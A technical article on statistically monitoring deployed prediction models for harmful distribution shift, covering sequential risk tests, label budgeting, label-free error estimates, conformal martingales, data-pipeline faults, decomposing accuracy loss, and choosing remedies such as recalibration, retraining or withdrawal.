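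Testing all the patients so far, instead of only the new ones, makes false alarms accumulate more slowly because each test reuses earlier patients, but the probability of at least one false alarm still approaches 100 percent as monitoring goes on. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this with a simulated coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. They computed a standard lower bound on the probability of heads, designed to have a 10 percent chance of being too high. The bound's error rate stayed within 10 percent when they fixed the sample size in advance. When they recomputed the bound as new tosses came in, the share of runs in which it had been too high at least once soon exceeded 10 percent.

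For an overall false-alarm rate δ of 5 percent, the Bonferroni correction would give each of 52 weekly tests a level of about 0.1 percent, but the hospital has to know the number of tests in advance. If monitoring has no end date, the hospital can give the i-th test a level of (6/π²) · δ/i². These levels add up to δ, with about 3 percent for the first test and 0.001 percent for the 52nd. Both corrections lose power when the tests overlap, because they don't account for the similarity between consecutive results. In the coin simulations, the corrected bounds were looser at every sample size than a bound built for continuous monitoring.

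### A risk test that stays valid at every check

Podkopaev and Ramdas's own test compares two bounds:

1. Use labelled source data to compute an upper bound, U, on the source risk. The probability that U is too low is at most δ_S.
2. After each new label from deployment, recompute a lower bound, L_t, on the deployment risk. The probability that L_t is too high at any time, however long monitoring lasts, is at most δ_T.
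3. Raise an alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

If the shift is benign, the deployment risk is at most the source risk plus ε, so the test can raise an alarm only if one of the bounds is wrong. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T. This guarantee holds for unshifted data and for benign covariate, label and concept shifts.

Suppose the model erred on 10 percent of 10,000 source cases, the tolerance is 5 points, and the error rate in deployment is 25 percent. The hospital accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and splits it equally between the two bounds. For n cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

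√(ln(1/0.025)/(2n)),

which is 1.4 points for the source data. The alarm threshold is then 10 + 1.4 + 5, or 16.4 percent. For a single check at a time fixed in advance, the lower bound passes this threshold after about 250 labelled cases, if the observed error rate is exactly 25 percent. An always-valid version of Hoeffding's bound needs about 410.

Hoeffding's bound is loose because it doesn't account for how much the losses vary. Podkopaev and Ramdas get tighter bounds from an imaginary betting game. To test whether the error rate is at most 16.4 percent, a gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it on each case. With the best stake for this example, a wrong prediction multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.53 and a right one by 0.90. If the error rate is 16.4 percent, the game is fair, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent.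 If the error rate is 25 percent, the wealth typically reaches 40 after about 150 cases. A real monitor needs more cases because it has to estimate the best stake from the incoming cases.

In experiments on corrupted images of digits, with a tolerance of 10 points, the only consistently harmful corruption was shifting the digits sideways or up and down, which was arguably the mildest to the human eye.

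The test also works on the circle example, where a straight line fits the source data but not the deployment data. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained logistic regression on 200 examples, used another 100 to bound the source risk, and set a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The test raised an alarm after only a few labels, partly because the harm was large (about 33 percentage points). With only 100 source examples, Hoeffding's margin on the source risk alone would be almost 14 percentage points, so the test can miss a moderate rise in error when the source sample is small.

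They add that covariate shift may not call for retraining if the model is close to the best possible classifier. That classifier predicts the more likely label for each input, so it stays the same when the mix of inputs changes. Its error rate can still rise if more of the inputs are ambiguous. The test would then correctly detect a loss of accuracy that no other model could avoid.

### Gradual drift and long good records

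When the error rate changes over time, the test tracks the running risk, which is the average risk so far. A long period of low error therefore delays the alarm after the error rate rises. Until the running risk passes the limit, the null hypothesis is true and the test should not raise an alarm, even if the model's recent error rate is far above the limit.

Gradual drift has a similar effect. If the error rate climbs steadily from the first case, the running risk climbs half as fast, so the current error rate is 10 points above the source rate when the running risk is 5 points above it. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a drift by raising the share of one class from 25 to 85 percent in steps, and their test consistently detected the harm. They had to replace the betting bound in this simulation because it assumes a constant error rate.

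A change-point version of the test avoids the dilution. It starts a new test at every case and raises an alarm when any of them fires. The test that starts when the errors rise leaves out the earlier cases, when errors were low. But this version has a weaker guarantee, that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. If δ is 5 percent, that is only 20 cases. Guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 cases requires a δ of 0.01 percent, and by Hoeffding's inequality that takes 2.5 times as many labelled cases as a level of 2.5 percent.

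A long average time to a false alarm can be misleading. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, constructs a rule that can fire on the first case in 99 percent of deployments. In the rest, it waits long enough to make the average as long as the user likes. A hospital should therefore ask for a limit on the probability of a false alarm within a set period, such as a year.

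### Deciding when to pay for labels

Cao's monitor provides such a limit. It uses the betting game to test whether the current risk exceeds a fixed level, τ. In one version, the gambler's wealth returns to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so a good record can't offset later evidence of harm. If the alarm threshold is A, the probability of a false alarm in the first m cases is at most m/A. A hospital with 100 admissions a day needs an A of 730,000 to keep the chance of a false alarm in a year to at most 5 percent.

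The number of cases needed to detect a rise in risk to r is roughly ln A / h, where

h = r · ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ)).

If τ is 15 percent and r is 25 percent, h is 0.034 and detection takes about 400 cases, provided the hospital labels all of them.

Suppose the hospital can label only 1 percent of cases. If it labels every hundredth patient, collecting 400 labels takes 40,000 patients, or more than a year. A better plan is to label sparsely while results look normal and label everyone once they look bad. Cao proves that any plan based only on past labels still adds a worst-case delay of about 1/b cases, where b is the share of cases labelled in normal operation. The delay arises because the error rate may rise just after the hospital has labelled someone, and here it is about 100 patients. Adding the 400 labelled patients brings the total delay to at least about 500, and it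 is not known whether any plan achieves this.

Unlabelled inputs can shorten the wait. Cao's second method requests every label when recent inputs look shifted, but the alarm depends only on the labels. A benign shift therefore adds labelling costs but is unlikely to cause a false alarm. In an idealized case with normally distributed inputs, the method removes the extra 100-patient delay. The method can't help if the risk rises while the inputs stay the same, so a hybrid version splits the labelling budget between it and a method based on past labels.

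A benign shift can waste many labels, because it may lead the monitor to request nearly all of them. Cao gives the example of a model that predicts income from Californian census data. Average inputs in Washington, DC and South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate was 14.9 percent in DC and 27.8 percent in South Dakota, compared with 17.1 percent in California. A monitor that watches average inputs would request labels in both places, and only those labels would show that the shift was harmful in South Dakota but not in DC.

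### Stretching true labels with a helper model

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* describes a method, PPRM, that needs some true labels at every step but supplements them with labels from a helper model. It estimates the current risk as

η · (helper loss on unlabelled cases) + (true loss on labelled cases) − η · (helper loss on labelled cases),

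where the helper loss is the loss of *f* if the helper's labels are correct, and η sets how much the estimate relies on the helper. The last two terms correct for the helper's mistakes.

Suppose *f* has an error rate of 18 percent on 1,500 unlabelled cases and 20 percent on 100 labelled ones, measured against the helper's labels. Measured against the true labels, its error rate on the labelled cases is 24 percent, so the helper's labels understate it by 4 points. With η equal to 1, the estimate is 18 + (24 − 20), or 22 percent. This estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the helper is. PPRM then applies the same two-bound test as Podkopaev and Ramdas, and the same limit on false alarms holds.

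A bad helper makes the estimate noisy, so PPRM adjusts η using past data. If the helper's losses correlate at 0.8 with the true losses and there are 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, the best η cuts the variance by 60 percent, the same reduction as having 2.5 times as many labels. With a correlation of 0.3, the cut is only 8 percent. The estimate can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the bound has to allow for a wider range of values, which offsets part of the gain.

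PPRM's measured savings over the labels-only test are modest. In one experiment, noise gradually degraded photographs, and each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images. The running risk passed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only test at about step 800. In another experiment, a small language model began to receive harder questions, and its running risk passed the limit at step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only test at about step 530. With a stronger helper, GPT-4.1, PPRM raised the alarm at step 450 on average. These experiments allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, and a stricter level would lengthen the delays.

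The deployed model *f* can act as its own helper, but not if the loss is the error rate, because its predictions always match its own labels. The paper instead used the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for the labels-only test.

PPRM's guarantee depends on the labelled and unlabelled cases coming from the same distribution at each step. If doctors label mainly the easy cases, the helper's mistakes on those cases are a poor guide to its mistakes on the rest, and the correction can be badly wrong.

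### Predicting the model's errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, do without deployment labels altogether. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a second model on labelled source data to estimate how large *f*'s error is on each input.
2. On other labelled source data, choose a cutoff for a "large" true error and a cutoff above which the second model flags an input. The flags should catch as many large errors as possible, with false flags making up no more than 20 percent of the total.
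3. In deployment, track the share of inputs flagged. Subtract the share of source inputs that were false flags, along with margins for sampling error. The result is a lower bound on the share of large errors.
4. Raise an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the source share by more than the tolerance.

Suppose 10 percent of source cases have large errors. The second model flags 9 percent of source cases, 7.2 percent correctly and 1.8 percent falsely. In deployment, it flags 20 percent. Before applying the margins, the method calculates that at least 18.2 percent of new cases have large errors, and compares this lower bound with the 10 percent at the source. A more sensitive version, which Amoukou and colleagues use in their main experiments, compares the bound with the 7.2 percent of source cases that the second model flagged correctly.

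The conclusion follows only if false flags are no more common in deployment than at the source. If the hospital starts to admit a kind of patient that the second model wrongly flags, all 11 extra points could be false flags, and the test would raise an alarm even though *f* was as accurate as before. If *f* makes new mistakes on inputs that the second model does not flag, the flagged share stays the same and the test misses them. The assumption about false flags held in only about half of the shifts tested, although in the other half the rate of false flags often rose by less than one percentage point.

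*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends risk monitoring to models that keep adapting during use. Its label-free version relies on a weaker assumption, that false flags rise by no more than the share of errors the flags miss. The bound still holds because the missed errors offset the extra false flags. In the experiment with noisy photographs, this version never raised an alarm during the period tested.

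Using census data, Amoukou and colleagues trained an income model for each US state on 2014 records and applied it to the other states over five years. Their test detected 48 percent of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9 percent of its alarms were false. It raised the alarm an average of about 430 cases after the shift began. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test detected 1 percent of the harmful shifts when applied directly to the estimated errors.

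The results on artificial shifts are harder to interpret because each method had its own standard for a harmful shift. The new method detected 83 percent of harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false, compared with 67 and 41 percent for the simple substitution. A shift counted as harmful for a method if that method would have raised an alarm given the true errors. On one dataset, 961 shifts were harmful by the new method's standard and 57 by the simple substitution's, so the two sets of figures describe different tasks.

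Amoukou and colleagues also compared their test with the Detectron on health-survey data in which the first 1,300 cases were unshifted. The Detectron raised an alarm on 66 percent of batches of 100 cases, although it should do so on only about 5 percent of unshifted batches. Either its calibration failed or the early cases already differed from the calibration data. With the largest batches, the Detectron detected 98 percent of harmful shifts, but 60 percent of its alarms were false. A test that always raised an alarm would do about as well if 40 percent of the shifts were harmful. Amoukou and colleagues' test detected 74 percent of harmful shifts, and 4 percent of its alarms were false.

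### Allowing for mild shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled data to test a different hypothesis: that the labels still depend on the inputs as they did in the source data, and that the monitor has correctly estimated how the inputs have changed.

For each new case, WATCH scores how far the prediction was from the truth. The p-value is roughly the share of scores on the source data that are at least as large. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but if predictions get worse, small p-values become more common. An imaginary gambler who bets on small p-values multiplies their wealth by 1.4 when the p-value is 0.1 and by 0.6 when it is 0.9. Statisticians call the record of this wealth a conformal test martingale. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 times its starting value limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm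 to 1 percent.

The ordinary version of this test also raises alarms for benign shifts, because the gambler can also bet on large p-values, which become common when predictions improve. WATCH avoids many such alarms by weighting the source scores. If dialysis patients become four times as common, their source scores count four times as much. WATCH uses a second martingale, computed only from the inputs, to decide when to begin weighting and to help identify the type of shift.

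In a test on medical spending data, the inputs changed after 500 cases without making the model's prediction intervals less reliable. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, while WATCH narrowed the intervals and raised none. In another experiment, WATCH raised no alarm when CIFAR-10 photographs were moderately brightened, but it did when 70 percent of them had the strongest brightening.

WATCH also detected concept shifts quickly. The table gives the average number of cases between the shift and the alarm. The first two columns compare tests that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent. The last two compare change-point versions with an average of 20,000 cases between false alarms.

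| Dataset | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, change-point | Podkopaev and Ramdas, change-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Most of WATCH's advantage disappears in the change-point comparison, so much of the gap in the first two columns probably comes from the running average, which stays lower because it includes earlier good cases.

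The error rate can rise without WATCH raising an alarm. In the earlier example, growth in group A raised the overall error rate from 5 to 11 percent, although the error rate within each group stayed the same. If WATCH estimates the weights correctly in such a case, the p-values stay evenly spread and it raises no alarm. If the model outputs intervals, the user can see them widen and take that as a warning. A hospital that sees only a single predicted class gets no such warning, so it should run a risk test as well.

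The false-alarm guarantee also has gaps. Early versions of the paper omitted a necessary assumption from the main theorem, and Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample and a correction. The assumption holds for the hypothesis that WATCH tests. But to save computation, the algorithm stops adding new cases to its comparison set once weighting begins, so the theorem directly covers only the first case after that point.

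Podkopaev and Ramdas found further weaknesses in ordinary martingales. A martingale doesn't grow if the shift is present from the first case and the sequence includes no source data, because there is nothing to compare the new cases with. Even when 100 unshifted cases came first, many runs missed a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. Slow harmful drift and slow benign drift also produced similar results. WATCH avoids the first problem because it starts with labelled source data.

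### Late labels

If labels arrive after a fixed delay, these tests keep their guarantees but raise the alarm later. If the hospital learns each patient's outcome after two weeks and admits 100 patients a day, it will have made 1,400 predictions before it can score the first. The label-free tests can provide a warning in the meantime.

Labels that arrive at different speeds cause a more serious problem. A hospital learns of a death on the day it happens, but it can confirm two-week survival only after two weeks. Suppose that 20 of 700 patients die within a week of admission and the model predicted only ten of those deaths. A monitor that scores labels as they arrive would then report a 50 percent error rate, even if the model turns out to be right about almost everyone else. The hospital should score each patient only after the full two weeks, even when it knows the outcome sooner.

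### Labels for only some cases

A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it approves 70 percent of applicants and its model is wrong about 5 percent of those. The bank can't learn how often the model is wrong about the other 30 percent by collecting more labels from the approved group, just as with the patients over 90 whom the first hospital never saw.

Cao proves a general form of this limit. If labels are available only in one region of the inputs, a monitor can establish that the risk exceeds τ only if the errors in that region alone, as a share of all cases, exceed τ. If τ is 10 percent, the bank's monitor could never justify an alarm, because the observable errors amount to only 3.5 percent of all applicants.

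The remedy is to label a small random sample of the missing group. The bank could approve a random 2 percent of the applicants it would otherwise reject and count each of them 50 times. Among 10,000 applicants, this gives 60 labels. If the model is wrong about 40 percent of the would-be rejects, the standard error for that group is about 6 points, which adds about 2 points of uncertainty to the overall error rate. These loans cost money, but without them the bank can't tell whether the model has begun to reject good customers.

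Selection can also exaggerate harm. If a hospital reviews only the predictions that doctors complain about, it will find a high error rate even in a good model. A rise in that rate may mean only that doctors have become better at spotting mistakes.

### Labels that the prediction has changed

A model that predicts deaths is useful if doctors can prevent some of them, but each death they prevent makes a correct prediction look like an error. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 80 would die under ordinary care, and extra treatment saves 30 of those 80. The records then show 50 false alarms instead of 20, and this increase may trigger a risk test even though it came from patients the model helped save.

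The reverse, where a prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts, is more dangerous because the measured error rate falls as the harm grows. If doctors withhold treatment from patients whom the model expects to die, some who would have survived with treatment will die, and their deaths will count as correct predictions.

More labels of the same kind can't solve either problem, because they no longer show what would have happened without the prediction. The hospital can measure a baseline by running the model silently for a few months before doctors see its output. To keep monitoring after that, it could hide the prediction for a random 5 percent of patients, where this is ethical. At 100 admissions a day, it would take 80 days to collect 400 labels from these patients. Where hiding predictions would be unethical, the hospital should at least record which treatments the predictions led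 to, so that reviewers can tell wrong predictions from deaths that treatment prevented.

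## Finding the cause of an alarm

The same change in a model's recorded inputs can have several causes, and each needs a different response. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. Recorded listening may fall because people have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave. It may also fall because a database join, the step that matches subscribers to their listening history, has failed and the system has filled the gaps with zeros. Those subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

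A failed join needs to be repaired, while a real change in the audience may call for new training data. If a rival service cuts its prices and people who listen as much as ever leave more often, the old labels reflect a relation between listening and leaving that no longer holds. More training on them would not help.

A wrong guess about the cause also makes estimates of the damage inaccurate. Leest and colleagues simulated the first two causes and estimated the model's F1 score by reweighting labelled source data, a method that assumes covariate shift. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The estimate was off by 0.01 when habits had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. In the second case, an estimate that assumed no change at all would have been off by only 0.09.

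### What input tests miss

An experiment in *When to Trust a PFN* examined whether CALD, the paper's label-free test, detects a shift in which the labels change but the inputs don't. On ten datasets, the researchers permuted the true labels of the new batch, which meant swapping the two labels when there were only two classes. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, but on nine of the ten datasets, CALD's AUROC for telling these batches from source batches stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. The exception was Covertype, where the sampling method had also slightly altered the inputs.

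No other result was possible, because CALD, like the Detectron and D3M, never sees the new labels.

The researchers also simulated label shift by changing how common each class was. CALD detected this on seven datasets with an AUROC of at least 0.92, although accuracy barely changed. It missed the shift on Bank and Diabetes, where the classes have such similar inputs that changing their frequencies hardly changes the overall mix of inputs. The heart-disease result is weak evidence because the AUROC was already 0.88 with no shift.

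An alarm may therefore come from covariate shift, label shift or a data fault, and a model can become useless without setting one off.

### Checking the data pipeline

Checking for data faults is the best first step, because a hospital can often find them without new labels. Leest and colleagues list six kinds, which this section illustrates with hospital examples.

| Fault | Hospital example | Record that would reveal it |
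|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Ages stop arriving | Share of blanks before the system fills them in |
| Failed join | Patients lose their link to earlier admissions | Whether each match succeeded |
| Stale snapshot | The model receives last week's laboratory results | Age of the data |
| Delayed events | Vital signs arrive 20 minutes late | Time of the last event processed |
| Changed mapping | An admission code gets a new meaning | Source value next to the resulting feature |
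| Software update | A new version reports glucose in other units | Version number on each record |

A change in how data are recorded can affect a whole hospital for years. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied predictions of death using the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. The hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases in that period, which raised the number of available codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. The researchers mapped both editions onto shared chapters, but the data still fell into two periods, before and after the switch. These periods were significantly associated with differences in model performance. This is only an association, and the dates may be wrong by a year, so other changes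 at about the same time could have contributed.

Once a hospital has found a fault, it needs to know how much the fault matters. Counterfactual model testing, the method of Leest and colleagues, answers this by damaging the labelled source data in the same way. Suppose ages are missing for 60 percent of new patients. The hospital would

1. delete the age in a random 60 percent of its source records and fill the gaps as the live system does,
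2. reweight those records so that features the fault did not touch are distributed as they are among the new patients,
3. run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known labels, and
4. repeat the test with the ages intact.

Step 3 estimates the model's current performance, and the difference between the results of steps 3 and 4 estimates how much a repair would improve it. On twelve tabular datasets with simulated missing values, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for ordinary reweighting and 3.4 for assuming no change.

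In a simulation of twelve weeks at the streaming service, where labels took 37 days to arrive, the method helped to rank repairs. In week 6, a join failed for many subscribers, but fixing it would have helped little. The method correctly identified that correcting a changed payment code would have helped most. But it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. A concept shift is a possible explanation, since step 2 assumes that the untouched features still have the same relation to the outcome.

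The experiments were also easier than real life, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main comparisons, gave the method full information about them. When they introduced four faults at once and withheld some of them from the method, its errors grew.

### Comparing features and subgroups

If the pipeline is sound, the next step is to find which inputs have changed. A domain classifier, trained to tell old inputs from new ones, can help because the user can check which features it relies on. Comparing features one at a time is simpler but misses new combinations of familiar values.

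With labels from both sites, the user can also look for the patients for whom the model now performs worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* proposes a two-stage test called SHIFT. The first stage tests whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance in any subgroup above a minimum size. It tests separately for changed inputs and changed outcomes, which may affect different patients. The second stage looks for a small set of features that would explain the decline.

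The second stage flags a set of features unless the data rule it out as an explanation for the alarm. With few labels, the data can rule out very little, so a long list of flagged sets may reflect a small sample rather than many causes.

### Labelling a small sample

The hospital should label a random sample of inputs to estimate the error rate and, separately, a sample of the most atypical inputs to look for impossible values or an unfamiliar kind of patient. If the model errs on 18.5 percent of new patients, labeling 200 of them at random will usually give an estimate within about 5 percentage points of that rate.

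To check for concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, the hospital has to compare outcomes for similar patients at both sites. These are the patients whose site the domain classifier predicts least reliably, so the hospital should look for them in the random sample, which will include some, and not in the atypical sample.

### Splitting the loss of accuracy

Let r_P(x) be the model's error rate on input x when the label follows the source relation, and r_Q(x) its error rate when the label follows the relation in deployment. The simplest way to split a rise in risk is into the change in the average of r_P when the inputs move from P to Q, and the average of r_Q − r_P over Q. This split fails for patients over 90 if the source hospital never had any, because the source data do not determine r_P for them.

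Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, solve this by comparing the two relations only on inputs that are common at both sites. They define a shared distribution, S, which gives input x a probability proportional to

P(x) · Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)).

This is zero wherever either site has no data. The rise in risk is then the sum of three terms, where E_S is the average over the shared distribution:

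- E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P], the effect of more hard inputs of a familiar kind,
- E_S[r_Q − r_P], the effect of a changed relation between inputs and labels, and
- E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q], the effect of inputs that were rare or absent at the source.

Suppose the two hospitals have the following patients, with all figures in percent.

| Patients | Share, first hospital | Share, second hospital | Share in S | Error rate, first | Error rate, second |
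|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 65 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 66 to 90 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Over 90 | 0 | 30 | 0 | unknown | 30 |

The overall error rate is 9 percent at the first hospital and 18.5 percent at the second. Over the shared distribution, the error rate is 10 percent with the first hospital's error rates and 12.5 percent with the second's. The three terms are therefore 1, 2.5 and 6 points, which add up to the increase of 9.5 points. Most of the increase comes from patients over 90, so the hospital mainly needs labelled records of such patients.

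Real inputs do not come in three tidy groups, so Cai and colleagues estimate the terms with a domain classifier:

1. Train the classifier on equal numbers of old and new inputs, or correct its probabilities if the numbers differ.
2. Weight each source example by the probability that it is new. In the example, this is 1/3 for patients up to 65 and 1/2 for those from 66 to 90.
3. Weight each new example by the probability that it came from the source, which is 2/3, 1/2 and 0 for the three groups.
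4. Compute the model's average loss on each sample with and without the weights, and subtract the four averages in turn.

A small sample may support only part of the diagnosis. With 200 random labels from the second hospital, a large source sample and accurate weights, the third term would be 6 points with a standard error of about 2. The second term would be 2.5 points with a standard error of about 2.7, too uncertain to show that the relation has changed. Reducing that standard error to one point would take about 1,500 labels.

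The split also depends on the choice of S. Cai and colleagues mention an alternative proportional to the smaller of P(x) and Q(x), which would give terms of 1.7, 2.9 and 4.9 points here. They found that the choice seldom changed conclusions much in practice, and they warn against reading too much into how the loss divides between the first and third terms. The method works only for losses that are averages over individual cases, which excludes F1 and AUROC.

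Cai and colleagues ran three tests on census data, in which the task was to predict who has a job. They built the shift themselves, so they could check the answer. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in points, for these tests and for two other cases in which networks classified land use from satellite images.

| Case | Hard familiar inputs | Changed relation | Rare or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
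| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Trained only on people up to 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Trained on too many people up to 25 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary network | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, domain-adversarial network | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the first case, people in Maryland were better educated, and education affects employment. Without education as a feature, people with identical records had different chances of having a job in the two states. Including it raised the model's accuracy in Maryland from 61 to 70 percent. Concept shift can thus be a sign of a missing feature.

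The satellite cases show that the diagnosis also depends on how the model represents its inputs. The researchers applied the method to the internal features of two networks, the second of which was trained with a domain-adversarial method that makes old and new features hard to tell apart. This training reduced the losses due to changed inputs, but the loss due to a changed relation between features and labels rose by about as much, and both networks lost about 7 points in total. An input test on the second network's features would have had less to detect, although the total loss was nearly the same.

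None of this shows whether the relation has changed for patients over 90. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, note that the usual definition of concept shift is meaningless where one site has no data. They propose matching each source input to nearby new inputs and comparing the labels within each pair. Their measure is always defined, but it compares labels at similar inputs rather than identical ones. If it matches patients of 95 with patients of 88, it may report a concept shift merely because older patients die more often.

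### Two classifiers instead of one

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, tests for a changed relation without using the base model. One classifier guesses which site an example came from using its inputs alone, and a second also sees the label. The measure is

D = (loss of the first classifier) − (loss of the second),

where the loss is cross-entropy on held-out examples, half from each site. If patients with the same records have the same outcomes at both hospitals, the outcome gives no further clue to the hospital, and D is zero however much the inputs differ.

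Suppose the inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals, but 20 percent of patients with a given record die at one and 40 percent at the other. The first classifier can only guess, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.693. The second can use the outcome as a weak clue, which lowers its loss to 0.669 and gives a D of 0.024.

Across 202 pairs of datasets, D separated concept shifts from covariate shifts perfectly (AUC 1.0). A nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity also scored 1.0, but it failed when the data had many features. The other eight measures scored between 0 and 0.90. Maximum mean discrepancy scored 0 because it measures only changes in the inputs, and so it ranked every covariate shift above every concept shift.

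A low D is inconclusive when the inputs differ greatly. If the first classifier can already identify the hospital from the inputs, the outcome can add little information, even if the relation has changed. A high D can also mislead if the first classifier is too simple, because the outcome may carry information about input differences that this classifier missed. D can't show whether a changed relation has made the base model's predictions worse, because it doesn't involve that model.

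### How often the relation changes

The best evidence on how often concept shift occurs comes from tabular data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the decomposition of Cai and colleagues to 169 pairs of places or periods between which a model lost more than 8 points of accuracy. Concept shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87 percent of the pairs, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80 percent.

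A model that predicted incomes in California lost 10.3 points of accuracy when applied to Puerto Rico, and the method attributed 89 percent of that loss to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. A taxi model lost 16.1 points when moved from New York to Bogotá, and the method attributed all of the loss to a changed relation. On public health insurance data, accuracy fell by 6.4 points from 2010 to 2017, but the method attributed only 13 percent of that loss to a changed relation.

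Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) report the same pattern in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a later version of the study with eight datasets and 172 pairs. The two versions overlap, so the later one isn't independent confirmation. The 169 pairs are also not a random sample of shifts, since all of them involved large losses and most compared places. They resemble a hospital adopting a model from elsewhere more than a hospital monitoring its own patients from year to year.

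Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features explain the pattern. A census record, for example, omits the local cost of living. A photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so covariate shift is a more plausible assumption for images. In healthcare, shifts that combine several types are "more common than not", according to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026).

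Label-free estimates of harm may therefore be far too low for tabular models that move between sites. If the attribution for Puerto Rico is right, even a perfect estimate under the covariate-shift assumption would have predicted a loss of roughly one point, when the actual loss was ten. An input test might still have raised an alarm, but the change it detected would have caused little of that loss. A hospital that adopts such a model should label a random sample of its own patients at the start, even if no test has raised an alarm.

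## Retraining, restricting or withdrawing the model

### The case for acting on the whole model

A hospital accepts a model because of its error rate in validation. Once the hospital's patients differ from those in the validation set, nobody has measured how often the model errs on its current patients. This uncertainty applies to every prediction, including those for patients who look ordinary. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore argue that detecting a shift between whole distributions can help determine when to remove a model from use and retrain it.

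Abstaining on unusual inputs is no substitute for changing the model, or how the hospital uses it, if most errors fall on ordinary-looking inputs. Suppose a model's error rate has risen from 5 to 11 percent, and unusual and ordinary patients are equally likely to get a wrong prediction. Among 1,000 patients, the model makes 110 mistakes. If a single-input detector refers the 50 most unusual patients to a doctor, about 105 mistakes remain among the other 950.

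However, an alarm doesn't establish that the error rate has risen. The shift may be benign, or harmful but tiny. Suppose the share of patients over 65 rises from 40 to 42 percent, and the model errs on 15 percent of them and 5 percent of everyone else. With batches of 10,000 patients, a rise that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 40,000 unshifted batches, so a test would almost certainly raise an alarm. Yet the error rate would rise only from 9 to 9.2 percent. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, warn that even tests of performance itself can trigger updates for statistically significant changes that don't matter clinically.

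An alarm should therefore lead to a review before the hospital pays for a new model. Staff would check for data faults and label a random sample of recent cases. If mistakes could do serious harm and a good alternative is available, the hospital can suspend the model until the review ends.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The right remedy depends on what the review finds.

| Option | When it suits | Main limitation |
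|---|---|---|
| Keep the model and watch it | Any rise in error is within the tolerance | The model may get worse later |
| Recalibrate | The model ranks patients well, but its probabilities are too high or too low | It cannot improve the ranking |
| Restrict | The errors are concentrated in a group that staff can recognize | That group needs another source of predictions |
| Reweight old data and retrain | The shift is a covariate shift, and the old data cover every group | The old data carry less information about the new patients |
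| Collect new labels and retrain | There are new kinds of patient, or the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed | It is slow and expensive |
| Withdraw | The alternative makes fewer or less costly mistakes | Every patient loses the model's help |

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues give similar advice in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to a medical journal. They recommend recalibrating a model when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining it after doctors adopt a new therapy. A hospital might use different models at different times of year for seasonal illnesses. It may need to switch a model off temporarily after an unexpected event such as a new disease.

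Sometimes the problem can be fixed without changing the model. The supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence" describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its record-keeping software. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Researchers changed how they prepared the inputs, and the model then worked with both the old and new software.

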